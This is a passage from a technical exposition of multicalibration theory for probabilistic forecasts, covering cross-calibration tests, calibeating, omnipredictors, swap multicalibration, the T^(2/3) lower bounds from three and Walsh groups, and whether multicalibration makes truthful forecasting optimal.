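*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) extends the idea to sequential forecasting. For each pair of actions, it compares the forecast payoff of one action with its actual payoff in the rounds when the reader chose the other. Its procedure makes the average gap between the two shrink like 1/√T over T rounds, for any sequence of outcomes. The procedure has to blur the boundary between actions slightly, so that a tiny change in a forecast cannot move a whole round from one group to another. It also has to solve an optimisation problem in each round, which can be hard.

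### Testing forecasters against each other

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, sort the rounds by what several forecasters announce at once. Their cross-calibration test divides the range from 0 to 1 into at least five equal intervals. In each round, all the forecasters name an interval at the same time. For every combination l of intervals, the tester computes

frequency(l) = events in rounds with combination l / number of rounds with combination l

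A forecaster passes if this frequency settles inside the interval she named for every combination that keeps recurring. If one forecaster keeps putting the chance of higher unemployment at 40% while another puts it at 30%, the frequency in those rounds cannot match both, so at least one of them fails.

This test would expose the strategic forecaster in the three-round blocks, because the event never happens in the rounds when she announces 50% and a truthful rival announces 0%.

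Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert passes with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do. If a true expert is present, a charlatan fails with probability 1 for all but a topologically small ("category one") set of processes. To pass, he must name the expert's interval or a neighbouring one in every round from some point on, and any given strategy can do this for only a small set of processes. The earlier theorem about manipulable tests does not apply, because the expert's forecasts give the tester information about the true process that the outcomes alone do not.

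A topologically small set can still include processes that matter in practice. Suppose it rains independently each day with a fixed chance. Whatever the chance of rain, a charlatan who always names the interval containing the past frequency of rain will eventually agree with the expert and pass the test, although by then he has learned which interval contains the true chance.

The test is weaker without a true expert, because a charlatan who knows the others' strategies can always find a strategy that passes. Feinberg and Stewart therefore use a stricter version, in which neighbouring intervals no longer share a boundary. If two charlatans cannot coordinate their random choices, they can both pass it only on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. Some true experts also fail the stricter version. If the chance of rain rises towards 10% without reaching it, an expert correctly names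 the interval below 10%, but the frequency of rain settles at exactly 10%, which belongs to the next interval.

### Calibeating

A forecaster who sees a rival's announcement first can use it to do better than the rival. Foster and Hart call this calibeating, which means beating the rival's squared error by at least its calibration part. Their method is to replace the rival's forecast with the frequency that has followed it so far:

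new forecast = past events after the rival's current forecast / past rounds with that forecast

Suppose a rival announces 70% on half of all days and 20% on the other half.

| Rival's forecast | Frequency of rain | Rival's squared error | Squared error if relabelled with the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.245 | 0.20 |

The difference, 0.045, is the rival's calibration part. The calibeater keeps the rival's sorting of the days, and any expertise behind it, and corrects only the labels.

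She does not know the final frequencies in advance, but using past averages instead adds little to her error. Foster and Hart show that over n rounds with the same rival forecast, it adds at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n to the total squared error, which is no more than ln n + 1. After 1,000 days in the example, the increase is at most 0.0144 per day, so her squared error is at most 0.2144. The guarantee holds for any weather and any rival. She may do worse at the start, however. If the first 70% day is dry and the second is wet, she announces 0% on the second, the worst possible forecast for that day.

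Calibeating does not improve on the forecasts of a rival who is already calibrated, even a strategic one. In the three-round blocks, for example, relabelling the strategic forecaster's 50% bin leaves it at 50%.

### Why a forecaster's own values are harder to handle

Once a rival's forecast is public, it is part of the context, so the calibeater knows which bin she is correcting before she chooses her own forecast. If the rival announces 30% today, and it has rained on 36% of the past days with that forecast, she announces 36%.

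Now suppose the 30% bin contains the days on which she herself forecast 30%. If she announces 36% instead, the day falls outside that bin, and the bin's surplus of rain remains. She needs a forecast equal to the past frequency of rain on days when she made that same forecast, and there may not be one. If there isn't, she can choose at random between neighbouring values, as in forecast hedging. Foster and Hart show that calibeating oneself is the same as being calibrated.

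The same circularity affects other groups that depend on her forecast. If her forecasts have been too high on days when people carry umbrellas, she may want to lower today's forecast. But a lower forecast could lead people to leave their umbrellas at home, and today would then count towards a different group.

This problem affects only forecasters who must be calibrated within each group without knowing the true probability. A forecaster who knows the probability and reports it has zero expected error in whichever groups her forecast puts the round.

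### Matching the best rival model

To beat several rivals at once, Lee and colleagues' method sorts the days by each rival's forecasts separately and requires calibration in every resulting bin. Sorting by the combination of all the forecasts would create too many bins, since 20 rivals with ten forecast values each can produce 10^20 combinations. The method's error bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals, and the method can beat every rival within each of a chosen family of groups as well as overall.

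This extends a batch result by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. They start with a family of groups and a collection of rival models. For each model h and forecast value v, they add the group of people to whom h gives v, called a level set:

g(x) = 1 if h(x) = v, and 0 otherwise

They prove that if forecasts are α-multicalibrated on the enlarged family, the forecasts' average squared distance from the true probabilities is less than 6α above the best rival's.

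The reason is easiest to see with exact calibration. If the rival gives a group of people v and the new model gives them u, their average true probability is u. The rival's squared error is therefore higher by (v − u)², so the new model does better wherever the two disagree. In the calibeating example, relabelling the rival's 70% bin as 40% reduces the squared error by 0.3² = 0.09 per day in that bin. If the new model can split the bin into equal halves with true probabilities of 10% and 70%, the reduction is 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

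An analyst can thus recalibrate an accurate but badly calibrated model, such as a neural network, without losing much accuracy. The guarantee is loose, though, because a tolerance of 0.01 allows the squared error to rise by almost 0.06, more than the 0.045 gained by calibeating in the example. The guarantee also covers only the listed rivals, so if all of them pool the same cases, the new model may too.

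A weaker condition, degree-2 multicalibration, is enough for some comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues show that forecasts meeting it have a squared error no higher, apart from a small margin, than any group function c(x) used as a forecast. If the whole population is one of the groups, the forecasts' errors are uncorrelated with both the forecasts and c(x). The squared distance from c to the truth is then the squared distance from c to the forecasts plus the squared distance from the forecasts to the truth.

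### Swap multicalibration

Ordinary multicalibration selects one group and adds up its errors at all forecast values. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, let the tester select a different group at each value:

swap multicalibration error (average per case) = average over v of max_c | average of c(x)(y − v) among cases with forecast v |

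Suppose half the cases have a forecast of 30% and the other half 70%. The entries below are the absolute averages in this formula.

| Forecast | City patients | Patients over 60 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The ordinary error is 0.02 and the swap error is 0.04. The swap version is the same as multicalibration on prediction-dependent groups g(x, v) = c_v(x), where c_v is the group the tester picks at forecast v. It catches errors that shift between groups as the forecast changes.

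With m forecast values, the swap error is at most m times the ordinary error, so the two conditions differ only in how much error they allow. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the original patching algorithm already produces swap-multicalibrated forecasts, because it checks every group separately at each forecast value.

### Omnipredictors

One rain forecast may help one person decide whether to cycle to work and another decide whether to move a wedding indoors. An omnipredictor is a single set of forecasts that is useful for many decisions, including ones nobody had in mind when training the model. For every loss function in a chosen class, a reader who takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast does nearly as well as the best rule in a comparison class C, even if that rule was tuned to that loss. Each rule in C maps the context directly to an action.

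Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and colleagues introduced omnipredictors and proved that multicalibration on C produces them for a broad class of convex losses. A loss is convex if averaging two actions never costs more than the average of their separate losses. With exact multicalibration, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take all the cases with forecast v, and any rule c(x) from the comparison class.
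2. Multicalibration makes c(x) uncorrelated with the outcome among these cases. Its average is therefore the same in cases where the event happens as in cases where it does not.
3. Because the loss is convex, replacing the rule's varying actions with their average does not raise the expected loss. Some fixed action is therefore at least as good as the rule.
4. The event happens in a fraction v of these cases, so the action that looks best at forecast v is the best fixed action.

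The strength of the guarantee depends on the comparison class C. If C contains only constant rules, a forecaster can announce the overall frequency every time and still be an omnipredictor.

Some decisions also have constraints, such as a limited supply of vaccines, so the best action for one patient depends on the forecasts for all the others. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) handles this by solving the whole allocation problem as if the forecasts were the true probabilities. When the losses are not convex, the method also requires the forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases for which a rival rule chooses the same action. These groups are again built from a rival's values.

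A swap omnipredictor must do well even if both the loss and the competing rule change with the forecast value. Gopalan and colleagues prove that swap omniprediction is equivalent to swap multicalibration, so swap omniprediction requires multicalibration. Ordinary omniprediction is strictly weaker and does not require multicalibration.

In the sequential setting, *Improved Bounds for Swap Multicalibration and Swap Omniprediction* (2025) gives a method whose squared swap error over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. To compute this error, square the largest gap at each forecast value, multiply by the number of rounds with that forecast, and add up the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the unsquared error is then at most √(T × T^(1/3)) = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the bounds are about 100 for the squared error and 10,000 for the unsquared error,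 ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that three non-overlapping groups that depend on the forecast are enough to force the T^(2/3) rate. These groups separate forecasts well above the true probability, well below it, and close to it. For groups that don't depend on the forecast, the paper's construction uses a family whose size grows like (log T)³.

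## Groups that make untruthful forecasts costly

The three groups in that result separate a forecaster's misreports from the chance errors she might use them to cancel. Natalie Collina and colleagues introduce the groups in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* to prove that multicalibration is harder to achieve than ordinary calibration when outcomes arrive one by one. Every strategy builds up error in at least one group, because untruthful forecasts add error to one and truthful forecasts let chance errors accumulate in another.

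### A process that reveals the true probability

In the process that Collina and colleagues construct, the context x is the true probability of the event, so a truthful forecaster only has to repeat it. The outcomes are independent, and the context cycles through the multiples of 1/m between 1/4 and 3/4, where m is about T^(1/3) and T is the number of rounds. With a million rounds, m is 100, so there are 51 contexts, from 25% to 75%, and each comes up about 19,600 times.

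The adversary fixes the process in advance and does not react to the forecasts. Randomising therefore gives the forecaster no advantage, because at least one of her possible draws does as well as their average.

The tester chooses a small margin η and puts each round into one of three groups, depending on the forecast v:

- the high group, if v is at least x + η
- the low group, if v is at most x − η
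- the near group, if v is within η of x

A truthful forecaster is always in the near group, and her only error comes from chance. Over 19,600 rounds with the same forecast, the number of events differs from its expected value by about 53 on average, so her total error over the 51 forecasts is about 2,700. The table, which uses a margin of 0.1 percentage points, compares her with two forecasters who pool. The second merges the contexts in threes, so those with probabilities of 29%, 30% and 31% all get a forecast of 30%.

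| Forecaster | Total ECE | High group | Low group | Near group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Merges three neighbours | 1,600 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Always 50% | 380 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 60 |

Pooling lowers the total ECE, as in earlier examples, but the multicalibration error rises from 2,700 to at least 3,300 for the second forecaster and 64,000 for the third.

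### What each kind of forecast adds

In the high group, each forecast exceeds the true probability x by at least η. The event happens with probability x whatever the forecaster has seen so far, so each round in this group adds at least η to the expected excess of forecasts over outcomes. These biases have the same sign, so they cannot cancel. In the low group, each forecast is at least η below x, and the shortfalls add up in the same way. If a forecaster deviates from x by at least η in B rounds on average, the expected errors in the two groups add up to at least ηB, so the multicalibration error is at least ηB/2.

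In the near group, the error has two parts. One is the drift between the forecasts and the true probabilities, which is less than η per round and less than ηT in total. The other is chance noise, which the forecaster would like to cancel between contexts. She can't, because η is at most half the gap between neighbouring contexts, so each forecast value is near only one of them. Splitting one context's rounds among several forecast values doesn't help either, since the sum of the absolute errors is at least the absolute value of their total. The error in the near group is therefore at least

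Σ_x | noise in the near rounds with context x | − ηT.

Error cancelling fails for a similar reason. Suppose 50 more events than expected have followed a forecaster's 30% forecasts. Under ordinary ECE, she could remove this surplus by announcing 30% on days when the true chance is 29%. Each such day reduces the surplus by 0.01 on average, so she would need about 5,000 of them. With the three groups, those days count towards the high group, so the surplus of 50 stays in the near group and the high group ends up with a shortage of 50.

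### Choosing rounds by past outcomes

The forecaster can still decide each round whether to stay near the truth. For example, she might announce 30% on the 30% days until the number of events exactly matches her forecasts, then announce something else on every later 30% day. The near group would then have no error for that context.

But if she stops early, most of her later 30% days become large deviations. Suppose she instead tells the truth for the first half of the 30% days and then waits until events and forecasts next balance. The difference between them behaves like a random walk and has only about a 50% chance of returning to zero during the second half. Her expected error in this context falls from 53 to about 38.

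Collina and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing rounds does much better. If a context comes up L times and the forecaster stays near the truth in at least a fixed fraction α of those rounds on average, the expected size of the noise is at least a constant times √L. The proof treats the accumulated noise as a martingale, meaning a running total whose next change averages zero given everything seen so far:

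1. Let N be the total noise in the rounds she keeps. She decides whether to keep a round before she sees its outcome, so its noise still averages zero. The cross terms in N² therefore vanish on average, and the expected value of N² is the expected sum of the variances in the rounds she keeps.
2. Each variance x(1 − x) is at least 3/16, because x lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The expected value of N² is therefore at least 3αL/16.
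3. This could still leave N at zero almost always and enormous on rare occasions. A bound on the fourth power rules that out, since the expected value of N⁴ is at most a constant times L².
4. It follows that N² exceeds half its average with a probability that does not shrink as L grows, so the average size of N is at least a constant times √L.

With 19,600 rounds and α = 1/2, the expected value of N² is at least about 1,840, which corresponds to a typical error of 43. If the forecaster keeps every round, the same bound gives a typical error of 61.

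### The T^(2/3) lower bound

The proof splits into two cases. If the forecaster makes at least T/4 large deviations on average, the multicalibration error is at least ηT/8. If she makes fewer, at least half of all rounds belong to contexts in which at least half of the forecasts are near the truth. The martingale argument applies to each of these contexts. There are about m of them with about T/m rounds each, so their noise adds up to about m × √(T/m) = √(mT).

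The margin η must be small enough that drift cannot cancel this noise, which limits it to a small constant times √(m/T). It must also be at most 1/(2m), so that each forecast is near only one context. The adversary wants both the noise and the penalty for deviating to be large. The table shows the trade-off for a million rounds, ignoring the constants in the proof.

| m | Noise, √(mT) | Largest margin η | Penalty for deviating, ηT |
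|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 0.0032 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.0005 | 500 |

The forecaster can choose the option with the smaller error, so the adversary does best when the two errors are similar. This happens when m is near T^(1/3), as in Hart's rounding argument. Both errors are then proportional to T^(2/3), so every forecaster's expected multicalibration error is at least a constant times T^(2/3), written Ω(T^(2/3)). The sequential algorithms described earlier achieve this rate up to logarithmic factors.

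The constant in the lower bound is small. With a margin of 0.001, the first case guarantees an error of only 125 over a million rounds, while the truthful forecaster's error is about 2,700. The theorem shows how fast the error must grow, but its constants are too loose to predict the error in a particular record.

A tester could rarely use these three groups in practice, because sorting forecasts into them requires the true probabilities, and a tester who had those would not need the forecaster.

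### A fixed number of groups that see only the context

Three groups are not enough if membership depends only on the context, because the forecaster can then run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration algorithm for each pattern of membership, as described earlier. The error this adds depends on the number of patterns.

Suppose the best ordinary algorithm keeps its expected total ECE over n rounds to at most R(n). With k yes/no groups there are at most 2^k patterns, and Collina and colleagues show that

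expected multicalibration error ≤ 2^k × R(T/2^k)

if R grows ever more slowly as n increases, as known guarantees do. If R(n) is proportional to n^a, the right-hand side is 2^(k(1−a)) times the bound for ordinary calibration. The exponent of Dai and Fishelson, about 0.663, makes this factor 2.0 for three groups and 10 for ten. The factor does not depend on T, so the rate stays the same.

Groups that do not overlap are even easier to handle. If each of a forecaster's 20 regions is a group, there are only 20 patterns, and each group's expected error is at most R(T/20) when the regions are equally common.

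Once k reaches log₂ T, the bound is useless because, ignoring constants, it exceeds the trivial limit of one unit of error per round. A natural remedy is to run fewer copies and mix their forecasts according to the context. Related methods in online learning often use one copy per group.

Collina and colleagues construct an example where this fails. The context is a number with k binary digits, and there is one group for each digit plus a group containing every round. The outcome is also a number between 0 and 1, and the context determines it exactly. There are N = 2^k possible outcomes, each in its own interval of width 1/N. Each copy chooses its forecast without seeing the context, so with M copies the mixture lands in the right interval at most a fraction M/N of the time on average. The resulting multicalibration error is at least

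(1/8) × (1 − M/N) × T/N².

With four digits and five copies, one for each group, this is about T/3,000, so the error per round does not shrink to zero as T grows. A forecaster who reads the context can have zero error in this example, so it rules out only one way of building algorithms.

### Walsh groups

Groups that depend only on the context cannot directly separate high forecasts from low ones. Collina and colleagues address this with a large family of groups based on Walsh patterns, which are sequences of plus and minus signs. They number the true means from 0 to m − 1 in increasing order, where m is now a power of two, and write the numbers in binary. Pattern j has a plus sign at mean s if the number of positions where j and s both have a 1 is even, and a minus sign if it is odd. With four means, the patterns are as follows.

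| Pattern | 25% (00) | 41.7% (01) | 58.3% (10) | 75% (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (00) | + | + | + | + |
| 1 (01) | + | − | + | − |
| 2 (10) | + | + | − | − |
| 3 (11) | + | − | − | + |

Pattern 0 is the group of all rounds, whose error is the ordinary ECE. Each of the other patterns splits the rounds into two groups, one for its plus signs and one for its minus signs. Pattern 2, for example, separates the two lower means from the two higher ones. A pattern's signed bias is the bias in its plus group minus the bias in its minus group.

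These patterns can measure how far forecasts are from the truth. The distance |v − x| equals v − x when the forecast is above the mean, and −(v − x) when it is below. To add up the distances for one forecast value, the tester therefore needs a plus sign at every mean below the forecast and a minus sign at every mean above it. For a forecast of 50%, that is pattern 2. For a forecast of 30% it is + − − −, which is not in the table, but

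(+ − − −) = ½ × (pattern 1 + pattern 2 + pattern 3 − pattern 0).

Suppose a forecaster announces 50% on 4,000 rounds, 1,000 for each mean. Her forecasts are too high by a total of 333 across the two lower means and too low by a total of 333 across the two higher ones. Her ordinary ECE is close to zero, but the two groups from pattern 2 each have an error of about 333, which together make up her total distance from the truth, 667.

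The same groups work for every forecast value, even though different values need different combinations of patterns. Each group's error is the sum of the absolute biases computed separately at each forecast value, so the proof can use a different combination at each value.

### Small multicalibration error forces forecasts close to the truth

Collina and colleagues turn this into a lemma that limits how untruthful a forecaster can be:

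expected Σ_t |v_t − x_t| ≤ C × log(m + 1) × expected multicalibration error

Here C is a constant. The tester sees outcomes, not distances from the truth. But given everything known before the outcome, its expected value is x, so replacing x with the outcome does not change the expected signed biases.

The logarithm comes from the weights in the combinations. In the four-mean example, patterns 1 and 3 each need a weight of at most ½ and pattern 2 needs at most 1, for a total of at most 2, which is log₂ 4. In a larger family, the patterns differ in how long each sign lasts before it can change. Many patterns have short blocks of signs and need only small weights, while the few with long blocks may need large ones. The total weight is at most 1 for each of the log₂ m block lengths, so the overall total is at most log₂ m.

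With Walsh patterns, the distance is at most (1 + 2 log₂ m) times the multicalibration error. For a more obvious family, with one group for each threshold containing all the means up to that threshold, the same argument would give a factor of roughly 2m. Any one forecast would require only one of these groups besides the group of all rounds, but forecasts at different values would require different groups.

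For a million rounds, m is 64 in Collina and colleagues' construction, so this factor is 13. A forecaster with an expected multicalibration error of 1,000 therefore has an expected total distance of at most 13,000, or an average of 1.3 percentage points per round.

The full family contains 2m − 1 groups, or about T^(1/3). Collina and colleagues reduce this to about log³ T by picking patterns at random, favouring those that need larger weights. The average of enough picks is within ½ of the correct sign at every mean, for every forecast value at once. These approximate signs capture at least half of each distance, so the factor in the lemma at most doubles.

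This reduction appears only for very long records. For m = 64, the proof's calculation requires about 2,600 random picks, although only 63 patterns exist besides pattern 0. The number of picks falls below the number of patterns only when m reaches around 65,000, which corresponds to more than 10^14 rounds.

### From closeness to the lower bound

The second lower bound uses almost the same process as the first. The context still reveals the true mean, and the means still cycle through evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4. But each outcome is now the mean plus or minus 1/4, with equal probability. Instead of a yes or no, the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, like the share of a county that gets rain. The noise therefore always has the same size, which simplifies the proof.

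The argument begins with the group of all rounds. Its error is at least the total noise, added up over forecast values, minus the forecaster's total distance from the truth. The proof must then show that someone who stays close to the truth cannot avoid the noise:

1. Staying close to the truth requires many different forecasts. If the forecaster uses one value often, it has to cover means that are far apart, and the distances add up. Let n_v be the number of rounds with forecast v, and D the total distance. Collina and colleagues prove that Σ_v √n_v is at least T / (4√(D + T/m + 1)).
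2. Each forecast value has its own running total of noise. In each round, the forecaster can look at these totals before choosing which one will receive the next piece of noise.
3. If she chooses a total that is not zero, the next piece is as likely to increase its size as to reduce it, so its expected size does not change. If she chooses a total that is exactly zero, its size always rises by 1/4. The expected final noise is therefore 1/4 times the expected number of times she chooses a total at zero.
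4. She would like to do this rarely, but random walks return to zero often. The expected square root of the time between returns is at most a constant times log T. Summing over all forecast values, the expected noise is at least a constant times Σ_v √n_v / log T.

The last two steps prevent a forecaster from gaining much by choosing where each error goes. In the earlier coin-tossing example, she cancelled a surplus by announcing a slightly higher chance of heads, which gave later errors a predictable direction. Here, any such shift adds to her distance from the truth, which counts against her under the closeness lemma.

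To complete the proof, suppose that the multicalibration error is far below T^(2/3). Ignoring logarithmic factors for now, the distance D is then at most about T^(2/3) by the closeness lemma. By Step 1, Σ_v √n_v is at least about T / √(T^(2/3)) = T^(2/3), so the noise is also about T^(2/3). The distance is too small to offset that much noise, which contradicts the assumption. Including the logarithmic factors gives a lower bound on the error of a constant times T^(2/3) / log² T.

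With 64 means and a million rounds, a truthful forecaster's total ECE is about 1,600. She can lower it to about 1,100 by pooling neighbouring means in pairs, but this raises her multicalibration error. The groups from pattern 1 separate the two means in each pair, and each of these groups then has an error of about 2,000.

This tester needs less information than the one with the three groups, because assigning cases to Walsh groups requires only their order by true probability, not the probabilities themselves. Even so, few testers could rank the cases that finely without good forecasts of their own.

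### How large the separation is

Under ordinary calibration, a forecaster can reduce her error by cancelling past errors in rounds with a different true probability, as the forecaster behind Dai and Fishelson's T^0.66294 guarantee does. Both theorems rule out this gain for multicalibration. On the processes above, such rounds either fall into a different group or move her forecast away from the true probability, so multicalibration error cannot fall below the T^(2/3) rate.

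The known gap is very small, since the two exponents differ by less than 0.004. Ignoring constants, T^0.66294 is only 5% below T^(2/3) after a million rounds, and the difference reaches a factor of two only after about 10^81 rounds. For the Walsh groups, the bound is T^(2/3) / log² T, which overtakes T^0.66294 only after about 10^1,960 rounds. The real gap could be much larger, because the best lower bound for ordinary calibration is only T^0.54389.

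The following table summarises the known rates for the hardest group families of each size, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Groups | Best guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 |
| Context only, growing more slowly than log T | T^0.66294 | T^0.54389 |
| Context only, between log T and log³ T | T^(2/3) | T^0.54389 |
| Context only, log³ T or more, up to a fixed power of T | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
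| Three groups that depend on the forecast | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

Collina and colleagues leave open the case where the number of context-only groups, k, grows with T but more slowly than log³ T. Their membership-pattern bound settles this case when k grows more slowly than log T, because the factor 2^(k(1−a)) then grows more slowly than any power of T and the exponent for ordinary calibration still applies. Growth rates between about log T and log³ T remain open.

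Log T groups may be too few for this kind of proof. About log₂ m binary-digit groups are enough to distinguish all the means, but they bound only the forecaster's squared distance from the truth, at about twice the multicalibration error. If that error is T^(2/3), the average distance could be as large as T^(−1/6), which is ten percentage points after a million rounds. The Walsh groups reduce that bound on the average distance to about T^(−1/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor.

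### Later results

Later work has extended these lower bounds without closing the gap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration is harder than ordinary calibration in the batch setting too. Its groups approximate the same threshold signs but come from error-correcting codes instead of Walsh patterns. In the batch setting, a fixed number of yes/no groups also does not change the rate, and the exact effect of a slowly growing number remains open.

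The T^(2/3) rate describes the worst case, and many sequences are easier. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, give an algorithm that keeps the worst-case rate and does better when the true probabilities have a simple structure. When the only group is the set of all rounds, its total error grows, up to logarithmic factors, like √T if the chance of rain never changes and like √(JT) if the chance is constant within each of J stretches. For ten stretches and a million rounds, √(JT) is about 3,200. The algorithm starts with a single forecast value and adds finer ones only where it has already made many forecasts, which avoids spreading the noise over unneeded values. When there are other groups, the error depends on how well a function of the context that takes only a few values can approximate the true probabilities, and on whether the groups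 can pick out that function's thresholds. In the hard processes above, the function needs about T^(1/3) values.

Worst-case error grows faster over time when there are more possible outcomes. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) consider forecasts that assign a probability to each of n outcomes. The worst-case error over T rounds then grows like T^(n/(n+1)), which is T^(2/3) for two outcomes and T^(11/12) for eleven. Over a million rounds, T^(11/12) is about 316,000. They build on Collina and colleagues' construction to prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors, again using about log³ T groups.

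## Whether multicalibration makes truthful forecasting the best policy

Multicalibration penalizes many misreports, and some researchers describe it as a way to enforce truthfulness. Qiao and Zhao write that it encourages forecasters to predict true probabilities because it measures calibration error over many subsets of cases. With unlimited data and fine enough groups, only truthful forecasts have zero error. Some misreports score as well as truthful forecasts when the groups are coarser, and they can score better in a finite record.

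### Unlimited data and a group for every context

Suppose the tester makes every context x a group of its own, and the record is so long that chance variation averages out. Let w(x) be the share of cases with context x, p(x) their true probability, and s(v, x) the fraction of them that receive forecast v. The average error in the group is then

w(x) × Σ_v s(v, x) | v − p(x) |

None of these terms can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Every forecast the forecaster uses for context x must therefore equal p(x). Randomising does not help her, because forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low both add to the error.

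A small multicalibration error is much weaker evidence of truthful forecasting than zero error. The average distance between forecast and truth in a context is the group's error divided by w(x), the context's frequency. With 1,000 equally common contexts, the multicalibration error must be below 0.00005 to guarantee that forecasts in every context are, on average, within five percentage points of the truth.

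With unlimited data, truthful forecasts have zero calibration error on every family of groups, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note. They also have zero error under ordinary calibration, so the truth is already a best report without the groups. Adding groups only removes misreports that would otherwise tie with the truth.

### What coarser groups leave open

Suppose half of cases belong to group A, where the chance of the event is 30%, and half to group B, where it is 70%. A forecaster who announces 50% for everyone is calibrated overall, but she is 20 points too high in A and 20 too low in B. Weighted by its share of cases, each group's error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the tester catches her.

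Now suppose that half the cases in A have a 25% chance and half have a 35% chance. If the forecaster announces 30% for all of them, her error in A is zero. The tester cannot distinguish her from someone who knows only the average for A.

When the groups do not overlap, the forecaster can merge cases within each group however she likes, provided she gives each merged set its average probability. If all the cases in a group have the same true probability, merging changes nothing and she has to announce that probability. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) states the general property that, among cases with the same forecast, membership in any group in the family cannot be used to distinguish the true probabilities from a constant.

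Calibration tests on overlapping groups can also miss large differences in risk. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of old city, young city, old country and young country patients. The chance of complications is 60% for old city and young country patients, and 40% for the other two sets. City, country, old and young patients each average 50%, so a forecast of 50% for everyone passes the test on all four groups and overall. The tester would have to add the combinations of place and age as groups to detect the difference.

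The same gap helps a forecaster who merges cases to steer a reader. In the earlier example, the chance of the event was 20% on half the days and 70% on the other half, and the reader acted when the forecast was 50% or more. Merging raised the share of days the reader acted from 50% to 83%. Suppose the tester checks summer and winter, which are equally long, separately.

| Season | Days with a 70% chance | Reader acts, truthful forecasts | Reader acts, steering forecasts |
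|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Winter | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Whole year | 50% | 50% | 75% |

In summer the average chance is 55%, so she can announce 55% every day. In winter she announces 50% on all the 70% days and on two sevenths of the 20% days. The seasonal groups reduce her influence only from 83% to 75%. With the same payoffs as before, the reader earns 0.05 per day, compared with nothing under the original steering and 0.20 with truthful forecasts. Groups that separated the 20% days from the 70% days would stop her, but the tester would have to know which days were 20% days and which were 70% days.

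### Finite records

In a finite record, a truthful forecaster has errors caused by chance, and merging cases within a group reduces these errors. Suppose there are 10,000 independent cases. Group A has 2,500 cases with a 25% chance and 2,500 with a 35% chance, and group B has 5,000 with a 70% chance. The table gives the expected total errors.

| Forecasts | Group A | Group B | All cases | Multicalibration error |
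|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 36 | 26 | 62 | 62 |
| 30% in A, 70% in B | 26 | 26 | 52 | 52 |
| 50% for everyone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 36 | 1,020 |

Under multicalibration, a forecaster's error rises if they merge forecasts across the two groups but falls if they merge them inside A. If the tester also makes the 25% cases and the 35% cases separate groups, the error of a forecaster who merges them rises to about 140, which is more than the truthful forecaster's. But this result depends on the length of the record. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the truthful forecaster's expected error is about 6.2, and announcing 30% throughout A instead lowers it to about 5.3, even with the extra groups.

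Making the groups ever smaller does not solve the problem. If no context repeats and each case is its own group, the error in each group is |y − v|, the absolute distance between the forecast and the outcome. The weather forecaster at the start was scored by this distance, which is why she announced 100% when she believed 70%. If these are the only groups, the multicalibration error is the largest such distance. A forecaster can keep it at 0.5 by always announcing 50%, while a truthful forecast of 70% misses by 0.7 whenever the event does not happen. The error in small groups is also hard to measure. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that finite-sample estimates for classification are mainly noise unless the analyst adjusts for the signal-to-noise ratio.

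No published paper appears to propose a truthful multicalibration measure, but one for the batch setting follows from the bias-plus-variance identity that Hartline and colleagues proved for squared bin errors. If the groups depend only on context, the forecaster cannot change who belongs to them, so the identity holds inside every group. Truthful forecasting then still minimizes the expected sum of squared errors over all the groups. Lu and colleagues use the same principle to average truthful errors over labels.

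The next table applies this to the 10,000 cases, with one bin for each forecast value. The figures are not yet divided by the square of the number of cases.

| Forecasts | Sum over A, B and all cases | With groups for the 25% and 35% cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4,200 | 5,200 |
| 30% in A, 70% in B | 4,200 | 36,500 |
| 50% for everyone | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |

Merging forecasts within group A now scores the same as truthful forecasting instead of better, and the extra groups break the tie. When forecasts rarely repeat, the analyst can keep the measure sound by using the averaged two-bin error in each group.

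For truthful forecasting to be the best policy, the analyst has to add the groups' errors rather than take the largest. Suppose there are only two groups, each containing one case with a 70% chance. The larger squared error averages 0.294 if the forecaster is truthful and 0.25 if she announces 50% for both. The largest error usually comes from whichever group had the worst luck, so taking the largest gives her a reason to hedge.

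None of this carries over exactly to the sequential setting, where the forecaster can choose later biases to offset earlier noise. If the tester records nothing that distinguishes the rounds, a multicalibration measure is an ordinary calibration measure. Gokul and colleagues proved that no complete and sound calibration measure is exactly truthful in this setting.

### A lower bound on one sequence

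The theorems about the three groups and the Walsh groups might seem to contradict this, because they show that untruthful forecasts are costly. But they are lower bounds, and a lower bound is a different kind of statement from incentive compatibility:

- A lower bound means that there is some process on which every strategy has an error of at least a certain size.
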